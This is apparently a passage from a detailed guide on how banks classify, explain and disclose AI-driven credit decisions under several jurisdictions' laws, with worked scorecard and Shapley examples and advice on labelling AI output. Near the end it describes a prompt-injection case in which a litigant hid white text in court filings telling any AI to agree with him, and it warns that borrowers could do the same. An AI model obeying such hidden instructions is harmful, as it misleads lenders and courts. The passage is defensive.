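| Trigger | Law | Fact that settles it | Does a genuine human decision switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated | GDPR Article 22; UK Articles 22A to 22D | Whether a person meaningfully considered the case before the outcome took effect | Yes |
| Involves automated processing | EU Consumer Credit Directive | Whether the creditworthiness assessment used any automated processing of personal data | No |
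| Materially influence | Colorado's act | Whether the output was more than a minimal factor and affected the outcome | Only if the output did not affect the outcome |
| High-risk system | EU AI Act | What the provider intends the system to do | No |
| Refusal of credit, whatever the method | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Whether the lender refused credit or worsened its terms | No |

California's test, "substantially replace", is close to "solely automated".

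A bank can normally decide once, when it first records a tool, whether the tool "involves automated processing" and whether it is a "high-risk system". The Commission reasons that adding a person does not change a system's high-risk status because it does not change what the system is for. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt a system from the category.

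The "solely automated" and "materially influence" tests are less stable because they depend on how staff use the output. If a bank halves its underwriting team and the remaining staff start confirming every recommendation without reading it, its refusals may become solely automated even though the model hasn't changed. ECOA's trigger is the easiest to apply because the lender only has to know that it refused someone.

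In ordinary consumer credit, anything that meets the test for being solely automated nearly always meets all the other tests too, but this isn't true for fraud.

### Four cases

The table assumes an ordinary credit card, a loan to buy a home, a personal current account and a small limited company. It also treats the AI Act's credit-scoring duties and Colorado's act as already in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the Colorado act.

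| Case | EU | UK | Federal US | Colorado | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model instantly declines a credit card | Solely automated; involves automated processing; high-risk | Solely automated | Reasons owed | Covered | 2018 principles and AI guidelines apply |
| Model recommends declining a mortgage and an underwriter signs off | High-risk; solely automated only if the sign-off is nominal | Solely automated only if the sign-off is nominal | Reasons owed | Covered if the recommendation affected the result | 2018 principles and AI guidelines apply |
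| Fraud model freezes an account | Probably solely automated; not high-risk | Probably solely automated | Usually no credit notice | Excluded | 2018 principles and AI guidelines apply |
| Generative tool drafts a company's credit memo | No trigger met | No trigger met | Reasons owed if the bank refuses | Not covered | AI guidelines apply |

The card decline meets every test. The result would likely differ only for a premium card, which would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category under the Commission's draft but remain covered by the GDPR and the credit directive.

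The EU credit directive does not cover loans for buying a home, so its right to human intervention does not apply to the mortgage. The scoring model is still high-risk under the AI Act, because the Commission lists support for mortgage decisions as an example and the underwriter's involvement does not affect the classification. In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply if the underwriter really considered the applicant's case. On the same facts, a US applicant would receive the reasons for the decision or notice of her right to them.

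The AI Act's exception for fraud detection keeps a model that freezes accounts out of the high-risk category, even though a freeze can leave someone unable to pay the rent that day, which is arguably worse than a refused loan. The Commission reads the exception as covering only systems whose main intended use is fraud detection, but it covers them even when their output later feeds a credit assessment. A tool that spots forged payslips can therefore stay out of the high-risk category even if it reduces an applicant's chance of a loan. A model built to predict repayment does not qualify for the exception just because it also catches some fraud. The Commission does not extend the exception to anti-money-laundering tools, but these fall outside the Act's credit-scoring entry anyway unless the bank also uses them to assess credit.

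Colorado also excludes fraud prevention, and ECOA covers credit, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary current account. That leaves the customer with the GDPR or its British counterpart, neither of which excludes fraud from its definition of an automated decision. The usual justification for the exclusions is that detailed reasons would help fraudsters. That is a good reason to limit explanations, but a poor reason to exempt the provider from designing the system so that staff can understand and reverse a freeze, since doing so would reveal nothing to a criminal.

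The credit memo differs because the applicant is a company. The European and Colorado tests protect individuals, and Colorado also excludes tools that only draft or summarise for human review. ECOA covers business credit, so a small bakery company refused a loan in Ohio is entitled to reasons, while one in Lyon has no such right under any of these tests. The baker's personal guarantee would not make the system high-risk in the EU, because the Commission regards the company as the main beneficiary of the loan. If the baker were a sole trader and the tool read her personal account and recommended a refusal, the system would probably be high-risk in the EU, and Colorado's act might apply too.

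Singapore's column hardly varies because its guidelines cover all AI. The amount of control still differs by tool, and the card model would probably need far more explanation and human oversight than the memo tool.

### A bought-in score that settles the matter

If a bank in the EU buys scores from a credit bureau and automatically refuses everyone below 520, each refusal is an automated decision. The bureau's score may be one too, because the SCHUFA judgment treats a score as an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it.

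The AI Act is less clear about the bank. In one of the Commission's examples, a credit agency runs a scoring system and shares the results with lenders. The system is high-risk even though a different company uses the score. But the example leaves open whether a bank that receives only a number also counts as a deployer. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer makes. If the bank is not a deployer, the applicant may struggle to use this right, because the agency would be the deployer but the bank would make the decision. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap under the GDPR and might do the same under the AI Act.

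The gap matters less for a personal loan, because the credit directive requires the lender to explain the assessment no matter who produced the score. A British bank would gain little by arguing that it only applies a fixed threshold, because the score is already an evaluation of the applicant. Any bank would do best to classify a score it buys as though it had built the model.

### A nominal sign-off

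A lender that refuses 3,000 applicants a week would need 300 hours of staff time to spend six minutes on each case, but only about eight hours to spend ten seconds on each. This makes it tempting to have an employee click "confirm" and call the decisions human.

The employee's click has no effect under the credit directive, the AI Act or ECOA. Under the GDPR and UK law, it would help only if the employee had really considered the case. In Colorado, the attorney general's draft presumption of influence would usually still apply. So the bank pays for eight hours of work, gets no legal benefit and creates records showing how little time each decision took.

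If a British bank wrongly classes a solely automated refusal as a human decision, the applicant will not get the information and review route that the law requires, and cannot easily discover the mistake. When it is unclear whether underwriters do more than confirm the tool's result, the bank should therefore class the decision as solely automated until it has evidence that they do.

### One global standard or local settings

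A bank that operates in many countries can apply the strictest rule everywhere or work out each tool's duties country by country. Applying the strictest rule everywhere means fewer classification mistakes and less rebuilding each time a law changes. It also gives customers in Singapore or Colorado protections before the local rules take effect.

The main weakness of a single global standard is that no one law is strictest on every point. American law is strict about giving reasons, the EU's credit directive about review after any automated assessment, and UK law about freezes that Colorado excludes. A global standard would have to combine all of these, and some parts would cause problems in other countries. Laws against money laundering often forbid a bank from telling a customer that it has reported a suspicion. A bank that promises a "right to human assessment" in a letter where no such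 right exists may also mislead the customer if it does not then provide the assessment.

Offering review on request where the law doesn't require it takes fairly little staff time, much less than putting a person into every decision. Suppose a bank refuses 60,000 people a year in places with no right of review (the figures are invented). If 3% ask for a review and each review takes 45 minutes, the bank needs 1,350 hours a year, less than one full-time employee. If an underwriter instead spent six minutes on every case before refusal, the bank would need 6,000 hours.

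A mix of common and local rules therefore seems best for most international banks. When they refuse credit in any country, they can give specific reasons, offer access to a person who can change the result, and keep a record of the decision. Deadlines, statements of legal rights, complaint bodies and the treatment of fraud should follow local rules. A lender that operates in only one country gains little from this approach and can follow that country's law.

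Banks should also avoid basing a worldwide standard on drafts. Details of the Commission's draft guidelines, such as the treatment of travel loans, could change. Even the final version will not be binding, though Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it.

### What to record in the inventory

Singapore's industry handbook, which Rajah & Tann Asia summarises, deals with finding AI uses, rating their risk and building an inventory. If the inventory is also to show which duties apply, it needs one entry for each use of a tool, with at least these fields:

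- the tool's name, version and owner, and the product and decision it serves
- the people or companies the output concerns, including sole traders and guarantors
- the personal data it uses, with health and other sensitive data marked, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU barred such data from consumer credit assessments
- the type of output, and the next person or system to receive it
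- the effect on the customer, including any effect on price
- the point at which a person considers the case, and that person's authority to change the result
- the customer's country, and state where relevant, and the bank's legal entity
- the supplier, its stated intended purpose, the bank's own modifications and any information the supplier withholds
- the answer under each trigger, with the reason, the version of the law or guidance used, the date and the name of whoever decided.

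The inventory entry for the model that sorts the nurse's payments might read: "Sorts payments; feeds income estimate and credit score; no review unless the case is referred; part of a high-risk system in the EU." If the entry said only "sorts payments", the bank would have classed the model as harmless.

The bank should reopen an entry when the model, the law, the supplier's terms or the staffing changes, or when a team starts using the output for something new. A new use is easy to miss, because an analyst can paste a summary tool's text into a refusal recommendation without anyone changing the software.

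## Telling customers that AI was used and why they were refused

Once a bank knows which duties a tool triggers, it has to write up to three messages to the customer: one before the decision, one with it, and a fuller one if the customer asks. In an invented example, an electrician applies in an app for a £5,000 loan. A model scores him at 612, below the cut-off of 640, and the app refuses him within a minute.

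### Before the decision

A pre-use notice has to reach the electrician while he can still act on it. In it, the bank should state whether the tool decides or only advises, what information it uses, and what he can do if the result goes against him. According to HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the annual report of Hamburg's data protection authority, the GDPR requires a lender that automates its decisions fully to explain the system's criteria in understandable terms when it collects the data. A bare mention of automated decision-making would fall short of that. A better notice might read:

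> An automated system decides most loan applications, usually within a minute. It looks at your income, how much of your card limits you use, any missed payments, how long you have had credit and how often you have applied for it recently. If your income has changed or comes from several sources, you can add payslips before you apply. If the system refuses your application, you can ask one of our lending staff to review it.

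The notice that AI is used belongs on the application form, just above the submit button, with a link to the details. Few applicants are likely to see it if it appears only in the privacy policy. Showing it after the credit bureau search is too late, because the search itself may appear on the applicant's file.

Notices about AI usually fail because they are too vague. "We may use automated technologies, including AI, to process your data" is true of nearly every bank and every product, so it gives customers no reason to do anything. A notice can also go out of date. If the bank starts feeding current-account transactions into the model, the notice's list of data is wrong from that day, so whoever updates the tool's inventory entry should also check the notice.

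### With the decision

The refusal letter matters most, because its reader has just lost something and wants to know why. The electrician's might read:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you the £5,000 loan you applied for on 2 December. An automated system made this decision. The main reasons were:
>
> - You were using 85% of your credit card limits (£3,400 of £4,000).
> - Your credit file shows a missed payment to a mobile phone company in March 2026.
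>
> Both facts came from the credit bureau named below. If either is wrong, or if we left out something important, you can reply to this message or call us. One of our lending staff will look at your application again and can change the decision. You can also ask us for a fuller explanation.

Each reason includes the value the bank relied on, which costs one line and lets a customer catch a mistake.

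The sentence about who decided must be true in each case. If an underwriter really weighed the application, the bank should instead write, "One of our lending staff made this decision, using a score from an automated system." The bank can put local rights in a separate block that it changes for each market. The customer should also be able to keep the letter. If an app displays the refusal once and then closes the application, the customer has nothing to show a debt adviser or an ombudsman.

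Refusal letters fail when the reasons are generic, too numerous or taken from a standard list that doesn't fit the case. Drafting the letters with a language model adds a newer risk, because the model can write a plausible reason that had no part in the score. A bank that uses a model this way should limit it to approved sentences, each tied to a reason code that the scoring system produced.

### On request, and two German fines

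A customer who asks for more information should get an explanation specific to their case, covering the data the bank used, where the data came from, the factors that decided the result, and how to contest it. Two German authorities have fined companies that sent general descriptions instead.

In the Berlin case, a customer applied online for a credit card. The bank's system asked about his income, occupation and personal details, added information from outside sources, and refused him without giving particular reasons. He had a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income, so he suspected a mistake and asked why. The bank sent him general information about its scoring method but would not explain why it considered him a poor risk. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) fined the bank €300,000, according to the commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*. The commissioner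 counted against the bank its high turnover and the fact that it had deliberately designed its application and information process this way. The commissioner reduced the fine because of the bank's admission and improvements, and the bank accepted it.

BlnBDI also said that an explanation of an automated card refusal must include the data behind the refusal, the factors in the decision, and the criteria for refusal as they applied to the individual. It considered that the customer could not sensibly contest a decision without reasons specific to his case.

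Hamburg's authority dealt with several similar complaints in 2025. A finance company had automatically refused card applications from people with good credit, then answered their questions too generally for them to understand the decisions. The company accepted a fine of €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The authority had reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process. HmbBfDI reported that it and the company developed wording that makes refusals understandable and still protects the company's legitimate secrets, so secrecy and clarity seem easier to balance than lenders sometimes suggest.

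Both companies were fined for giving poor answers, not for refusing a card or automating the decision. The fines were large by local standards. The Hamburg fine was nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 in fines that the authority had imposed in 2025 by the end of September. The Berlin fine was more than half of the €549,410 in fines imposed on private bodies in 2023, a total given in BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024).

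The complainants in both cities knew that their credit was good. An applicant with a patchier record might believe a vague refusal was justified even when it wasn't. Such mistakes may be fairly common. Banks and online retailers estimated that about 6% of credit refusals are unjustified, according to *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024), a press release from the German research institute institut für finanzdienstleistungen. At that rate, a lender that refuses 3,000 people a week wrongly refuses about 180 of them.

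### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

The bank has to calculate the two reasons in the electrician's letter. This is simplest with a points scorecard, which gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. To find the reasons, the bank compares his points on each characteristic with a reference and ranks the shortfalls. The table uses two references: the average points of applicants who only just passed, with scores from 640 to 652, and the most points anyone can get.

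| Characteristic | His value | His points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Maximum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 120 | 143 | −23 | 175 | −55 |
| Missed payments in two years | One | 150 | 168 | −18 | 190 | −40 |
| Age of oldest account | 6 years | 162 | 157 | +5 | 222 | −60 |
| Credit applications in six months | One | 180 | 178 | +2 | 195 | −15 |
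| Total | | 612 | 646 | −34 | 782 | −170 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, he does worst on card use and next worst on the missed payment. His reason codes are therefore "proportion of card limits in use too high" and "recent missed payment". He does slightly better than they do on the other two characteristics, so the bank should give only two reasons. Listing four would wrongly cite things that helped him as reasons for the refusal.

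If the bank compares the electrician's points with the maximum possible, the age of his oldest account becomes the top reason for refusing him. Hardly anyone has the decades of credit history that earn the full 222 points, so this comparison would put "credit history too short" at the top of a great many refusal letters. That would mislead the electrician, because his history is slightly better than that of people the bank approved.

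Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a bank may compare the applicant with either those at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two named methods can rank the reasons for refusal differently. If all applicants average 150 points for card use and 183 for missed payments, his gaps are 30 and 33, and missed payments become the first reason. A bank should therefore choose one reference, write down why, and use it in every case.

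### Finding the reasons in a complex model

A machine-learning model doesn't give each factor a set number of points that can be compared. High card use may lower an applicant's score slightly on its own but sharply when combined with a missed payment, and then it isn't obvious how much of the drop is due to each.

The usual answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Here the characteristics are the players, and the thing to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the reference. The method starts from the reference, switches the characteristics to the applicant's values one at a time, and notes how far the score moves at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on what has already changed, it averages over every possible order. For characteristic *i*, the Shapley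 value is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of characteristics, and the sum runs over every set *S* of characteristics that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when the characteristics in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have values taken from the reference group. The last bracket is the change in that average from adding *i* to *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

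Suppose such a model also scores the electrician at 612 and the reference group at 646 on average. His account age still adds 5 points and his applications add 2, regardless of the order in which the values are switched. Switching only card use to his value lowers the score by 8 points, switching only the missed payment lowers it by 15, and switching both lowers it by 41.

Four characteristics can be changed in 24 orders. Card use lowers the score by 8 points in the half where it changes before the missed payment, and by 26 in the half where it changes afterwards (the 41 points for both changes minus the 15 for the missed payment alone). Its Shapley value is the average, −17. The missed payment lowers the score by 15 points if it changes before card use and by 33 if it changes afterwards, so its Shapley value is −24. The four values, −24, −17, +5 and +2, add up to −34, which is the whole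 gap.

The electrician gets the same two reason codes from both models, but in the opposite order. The difference in order is correct because the models treat him differently. On an ordinary scorecard the two methods agree, because each step is the same size in any order, so the Shapley values equal the gaps in points.

The formula requires 16 combinations for four characteristics and more than a trillion for forty, so banks use software that samples the combinations or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation. Sampled values vary a little from run to run, so if two characteristics are nearly tied, the same applicant could get different reasons on different days unless the bank fixes the sample and stores the result.

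### When the inputs overlap

Correlated characteristics cause a different problem. Suppose the bank adds total card debt to the original scorecard. This overlaps heavily with card use, so after refitting, the electrician's 23-point loss might split into 12 for one and 11 for the other. The missed payment, still at 18, then becomes the main reason for his refusal, although his finances haven't changed. With more characteristics like these, card borrowing could drop off the list of reasons. Grouping related characteristics before ranking them solves this by restoring card borrowing to 23 points.

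Overlap also affects how the Shapley calculation fills in missing values. Drawing them freely from the reference group can create applicants who could not exist, such as someone who has no credit card but uses 85% of their card limit, and the model's score for such a person means little. The alternative is to draw only from people who resemble the applicant in the characteristics already switched, but that can attribute part of a lower score to a characteristic the model doesn't use. For example, if people who moved house recently miss more payments, "time at address" would get part of the electrician's loss even if the model doesn't use address data.

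The free draw seems the better choice for a refusal letter, because a lender has to name factors it actually used. The lender should still test how often this method produces applicants with impossible combinations of characteristics, and change linked characteristics together where that happens.

### What would have changed the result

A ranked reason shows the electrician what counted against him, but not what would have been enough for approval. A counterfactual shows what change would have been enough, and the EU's Court of Justice has suggested it as one way to explain a score. The electrician needs 28 more points. On the scorecard, using less than half of his card limits would earn him 150 points instead of 120 and bring his score to 642. Having no missed payment would bring it to 652. Making no recent applications would add at most 15 points, which is too few for approval.

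The Shapley values don't give these answers directly. In the complex model, card use has a value of −17, but replacing his card use with the reference group's would raise his score by 26 points on average, because it would also restore the points lost to the combination. His score would then be 638, which is still too low.

Since several changes would often be enough, the bank has to choose which to mention. The most useful is one that he can make and that involves few steps, so card use is a better choice than a payment he missed in March. The wording should be about the past. "We would have approved you" describes a calculation, whereas "we will approve you if" is a promise that the bank may break when it next moves its cut-off. A reply on request might then read:

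> You scored 612 and we needed 640. Compared with people who only just qualified, you lost 23 points because you were using 85% of your card limits and 18 because of the missed payment in March. You gained 7 for the length of your credit history and for having made few recent applications. If you had been using less than half of your card limits, you would have scored 642 and we would have approved this loan.

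### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

The best evidence on this comes from an online experiment with 8,860 British adults, reported in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw five invented applicants and a simple algorithm's decision on each. Participants had to accept or challenge every decision, and they earned money for correct answers.

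The algorithm correctly approved one applicant and correctly refused another. The other three refusals were mistakes. In the first, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant never had. In the second, it used only debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but did not explain how the algorithm used them. The second listed only the factors the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the result for the baseline and how far each of the others differed from it, in percentage points.

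| Outcome | Available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident to challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

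People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt better informed but made worse judgments. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. They did not design the experiment to test this hypothesis.

The experiment has limits that matter for banks. Every group received an explanation, so the results don't show that explaining a decision is worse than not explaining it. Participants knew that the algorithm could be wrong, which a real applicant may not suspect. In the two cases of faulty logic, a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment, so participants who accepted it weren't necessarily careless.

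Still, the results support two features of the electrician's letter. Printing the values is worth the space, because more than nine in ten people caught wrong data, the kind of error in the nurse's case, when they could compare them with the facts. Flaws in the model's logic are much harder to see, and a list of reasons may even hide them, so the letter also invites the electrician to mention anything the bank left out. A counterfactual such as "approved if you use less than half your limits" looks rather like the decision rule that did the most harm, because it encourages him to accept that card use should decide the matter. The experiment did not test counterfactuals, but this resemblance is a reason to keep them for the fuller reply and to repeat the invitation there.

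If a bank chose its letter by asking customers whether the information was sufficient, it would have chosen the version with the rule, which led to the worst judgements. A better test would be to plant errors in sample cases and count how many people find them. The Consumer Duty already requires British firms to test their communications where appropriate.

### What disclosure does to trust and sales

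Banks have a commercial reason not to tell customers when they use AI. In *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

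Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and bought less because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was objectively competent. The effect was weaker when customers had earlier experience with AI or were told later in the call. Later disclosure may suit a sales team, but it defeats the purpose of a notice that people are supposed to act on. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to lending. The study dates from before most people had used a chatbot, and someone who gets an unwanted sales call can lose interest without giving up anything they wanted, whereas the electrician wants the loan.

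Later research found an effect in the same direction in other settings. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarised thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including investors and legal analysts. People who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently trusted less. According to the abstract of the underlying paper, *The transparency dilemma*, this also happened to organisations such as investment funds, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

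That last result matters most for banks. Customers can demand information about automated decisions, authorities investigate complaints, and staff talk, so a bank that hides its models has a good chance of being found out. The experiments compared people who disclosed with people who did not, so the penalty may be smaller for a bank whose competitors must all publish similar notices. Schilke and Reimann are also unsure whether the penalty will last as AI becomes more common.

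The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, a study of 40 people reading news articles, found that a detailed disclosure of AI use lowered readers' trust in the news, but a one-line disclosure did not. Both led readers to check sources more often. If the same held for credit, a short notice would prompt customers to check the bank's facts with little loss of trust, but a small study of news readers is weak evidence for this.

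### Unread notices and gaming

People do notice a prominent AI notice, at least in an experiment, although the most common objection to notices is that nobody reads them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested notices in conversations about public policy, and 97.8% of the people who saw an AI label remembered it afterwards. Some of them may have guessed, since 29.5% of those who saw no label also reported one. If people who missed the label guessed "yes" at that same rate, about 97% actually noticed it. Fewer people, 79.1%, remembered a notice about the chatbot's intent to persuade them.

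People learned almost nothing new from the label, however, since 98% of those who didn't see one also recognised that they were talking to AI. The electrician would probably learn little from one either, because an applicant who hears back within a minute can guess that a computer decided, but not why or whom to call. So the objection is fair against general statements about AI, especially in privacy policies, but much weaker against giving reasons for a refusal. Reasons also do some good even when few people read them, because one persistent reader can expose a practice that affects thousands, as the Berlin customer did.

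Lenders also worry that explanations help people game the model. Whether the bank is harmed depends largely on what the applicant changes. If the electrician pays off £1,500 of card debt, his score rises and so does his ability to repay, so the bank loses nothing. If he borrows £1,500 from his brother for the week in which the bureau updates its file, his score rises by the same amount but his risk does not fall. He could also lie about his income. The bank can deal with both tricks by measuring card use over several months and checking income against payslips.

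Hundreds of applicants comparing their letters online could work out much of a scorecard, particularly if each letter included a counterfactual with an exact threshold, though a single letter reveals very little about the model. This is another reason to give counterfactuals only on request. For ordinary credit data the risk seems manageable, since American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusals for decades and still use scorecards.

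The worry that applicants will game the model is most serious for characteristics that are easy to fake and have no clear link to repayment, such as the type of phone someone applies from. Applicants who learned that their phone counted against them could apply from a different one, and the characteristic would stop predicting repayment. That is a better reason to leave the characteristic out of the model than to keep it secret.

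## Labelling AI output in the tools bank staff use

A bank can send customers accurate letters only if its staff know which figures came from a model. Those figures are hardest to identify in credit memos about companies.

Suppose a joinery firm asks for a loan to buy a cutting machine. The bank lends only if a firm's yearly cash from operations is at least 1.25 times its loan repayments. A language model reads the firm's bank statements and writes that the firm generated £96,000, or 1.6 times its repayments of £60,000. But the model has counted £24,000 from the sale of a van as payments from customers. The correct figures are £72,000 and 1.2 times, so the firm fails the test.

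### What to label

The simplest AI label covers a whole document. The National AI Centre's *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2026), an Australian government guide, has one, which says that AI assisted and that the centre's team kept full review and editorial control. That is enough for a guide, but on the joinery memo it would not help anyone find the van. A bank should label the smallest piece that someone could check or copy separately.

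- **A figure** gets a small mark beside it, whether it is a cash total in a memo or an alert score in a case system. Any figure that ordinary software calculates from it needs the mark too. The spreadsheet divided £96,000 by £60,000 correctly, but the 1.6 is still wrong.
- **A chart** needs a mark on each line or set of bars. Past sales from the accounts might be a solid line and the model's forecast a dashed one, with the word "forecast" inside the image so that it stays there when someone copies the picture.
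- **A paragraph** gets one label for its wording, and each number in it gets a link to its source. If the analyst adds a sentence, that sentence needs its own label.

Some uses of AI are too minor to need a label. The Australian guide, as quoted in HSF Kramer's *What does transparency for AI-generated content look like in practice* (2025), allows little or no labelling for things like grammar corrections in casual emails. A bank could likewise leave spelling corrections in a memo unlabelled, but it would need to label rewording, because changing "may repay" to "will repay" alters the case for the loan.

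### The four states

A label has to show what people have done with the output since the model produced it. Four states cover most cases.

| State | Meaning | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Nobody has changed or checked this version | The system, automatically |
| Edited | Someone has changed the wording or a figure | The system, when a person with editing rights saves a change |
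| Checked | A named person has compared every figure and claim with its source | A trained analyst; for larger loans, not the one who requested the draft |
| Approved | Someone with authority has accepted this version for a stated use | A credit manager or the committee |

An analyst can edit AI text without checking it, for example by tidying the joinery paragraph's style but leaving the £96,000 in place. A label that mentions human involvement may still lead readers to trust the unchecked text more. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge flawed arguments, participants who remembered their label gave an average trust rating of 3.34 to comments labelled "Human+AI" and 2.88 to those labelled "AI". The label for edited text should therefore read "edited, not checked" until someone has checked it.

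Any later edit should remove both the check and the approval from that passage, even if it only changes a comma. Software cannot reliably tell a harmless edit from one that changes the meaning, and rechecking a comma takes seconds. Nobody should be able to delete the record that AI wrote the first draft.

When the model reruns, its output should become a new version in the state "AI-generated". The old version keeps its check and approval, and the system shows the analyst what changed instead of replacing the approved text. If every word, figure and source is identical, the bank could carry the check forward, as long as it records doing so. Identical text is less likely with a language model than with a scorecard, because a language model can word its response to the same request differently. Banks can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness,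 to zero.

### The record behind the label

The visible label on the corrected joinery paragraph might read "AI draft, edited, checked 3 December, version 2". Clicking on it would open this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Passage | CF-0417, version 2 |
| Text | "The business generated £72,000 from operations in the year to September 2026, which covers annual repayments 1.2 times." |
| Model | Supplier's language model, release of 14 November 2026; bank's cash-flow instructions, version 6 |
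| Produced | 2 December 2026, 10:14 |
| Sources | Twelve monthly bank statements, management accounts and loan schedule, with a link from each figure to the page and line |
| Known limits | Sometimes counts one-off receipts as sales; cannot see accounts at other banks |
| Confidence | None shown, because the bank has not tested a score for this tool |
| Edit | P. Shah, analyst, 2 December, 11:02: took out £24,000 from the sale of a van |
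| Check | M. Owen, senior analyst, 3 December, 09:30: traced all figures to their sources and reviewed every receipt above £5,000 |
| Approval | R. Lind, credit manager, 3 December, 15:10: for the committee of 8 December only |
| Replaces | Version 1 (cover of 1.6 times), now marked "do not use" |

The model's exact release belongs in the record because suppliers change their products. Fintech News Singapore describes automatic patches that contracts don't specifically address. If a release misreads receipts, the bank can use the recorded release to find every affected memo.

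The bank should store the sources as the model received them, because a person and a machine can get different information from the same file. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a litigant who hid white text on a white background in court filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide the filing. A borrower could try the same thing in a business plan, and an analyst who looked only at the printed page would miss it.

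The record of a check includes the checker's name and a description of the work. Hopkins, a specialist in operational risk and investigations, would reject "a supervisor has checked it" as a control because it omits what the supervisor was looking for and how they could have found it. He also points out that a tool may save ten minutes of drafting but add fifteen minutes of checking. A bank can tell whether this is happening only if it records the time spent on both.

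### From the memo to a PDF, an email and a committee paper

A label that works only inside the bank's software is lost once the text leaves it. In the joinery case, suppose Shah exports the memo to PDF after Owen's check. The clickable mark won't work on paper, so the export should print the short label under the paragraph and put the full record in an appendix. The label also needs a date and a version number, because if a new bank statement arrives and the model writes version 3, the PDF will still show version 2 as checked.

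Email is riskier because copying text can lose the coloured badge beside it. Suppose that on 2 December, before finding the mistake, Shah copied version 1 into a message to a colleague who was preparing the committee paper. The software should add "AI draft, not checked, CF-0417 version 1" to the copied text as ordinary words. The colleague could delete those words, so this protects against forgetfulness but not against someone who wants to hide where the text came from.

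If the colleague pastes the paragraph into the committee paper without its label, the committee reads that the firm covers its repayments 1.6 times, comfortably above the minimum. The approved memo on file has the correct figure of 1.2, but the check has not kept the wrong figure from the committee. Something similar happened in a Florida appeal, where a lawyer told the court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft was filed. Hopkins concludes that approval should apply to one specific version.

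The safest design is for the committee paper to pull in the passage by its number. The template can then reject any version that nobody has approved for that meeting, and show a warning if a newer one exists. The system should also require a new check before anyone reuses the passage in another paper, such as next year's review of the loan, because Lind approved it for one committee on one date.

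### What banks recommend and what they do

The most detailed advice from banks themselves is in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking*, dated May 2025 and published in March 2026. Ten banks contributed, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase, and the association drew on more than thirty of its members' uses of generative AI.

The association recommends basing disclosure on the level of risk, not just on whether AI was involved. It advises banks to label AI-written document summaries in the interface, warn that they can be inaccurate, and link to the source material. It wants fact-checking reminders only where they would not be "overly burdensome or repetitive". Sampling is enough for most summaries, but for very high-risk uses banks should consider requiring someone to check all the extracted data. The association classes summaries that inform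 underwriting as high-risk, so the joinery paragraph would need rigorous controls and possibly a full check.

The handbook also suggests having employees agree, during their initial training, to take responsibility for their own use of AI. That seems fair only if the tools show them what they are taking responsibility for. The handbook leaves the design of labels largely to each bank.

These are recommendations drawn from experience, and the association does not attribute the controls to particular banks. By contrast, the toolkit from MindForge, a project led by Singapore's financial regulator, names some of the firms whose practices it describes. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) lists its contents as a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment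 firm. DBS tracks all its AI models in a central repository. It introduced CodeBuddy, its in-house coding assistant, in phases, with human oversight and strict controls on data.

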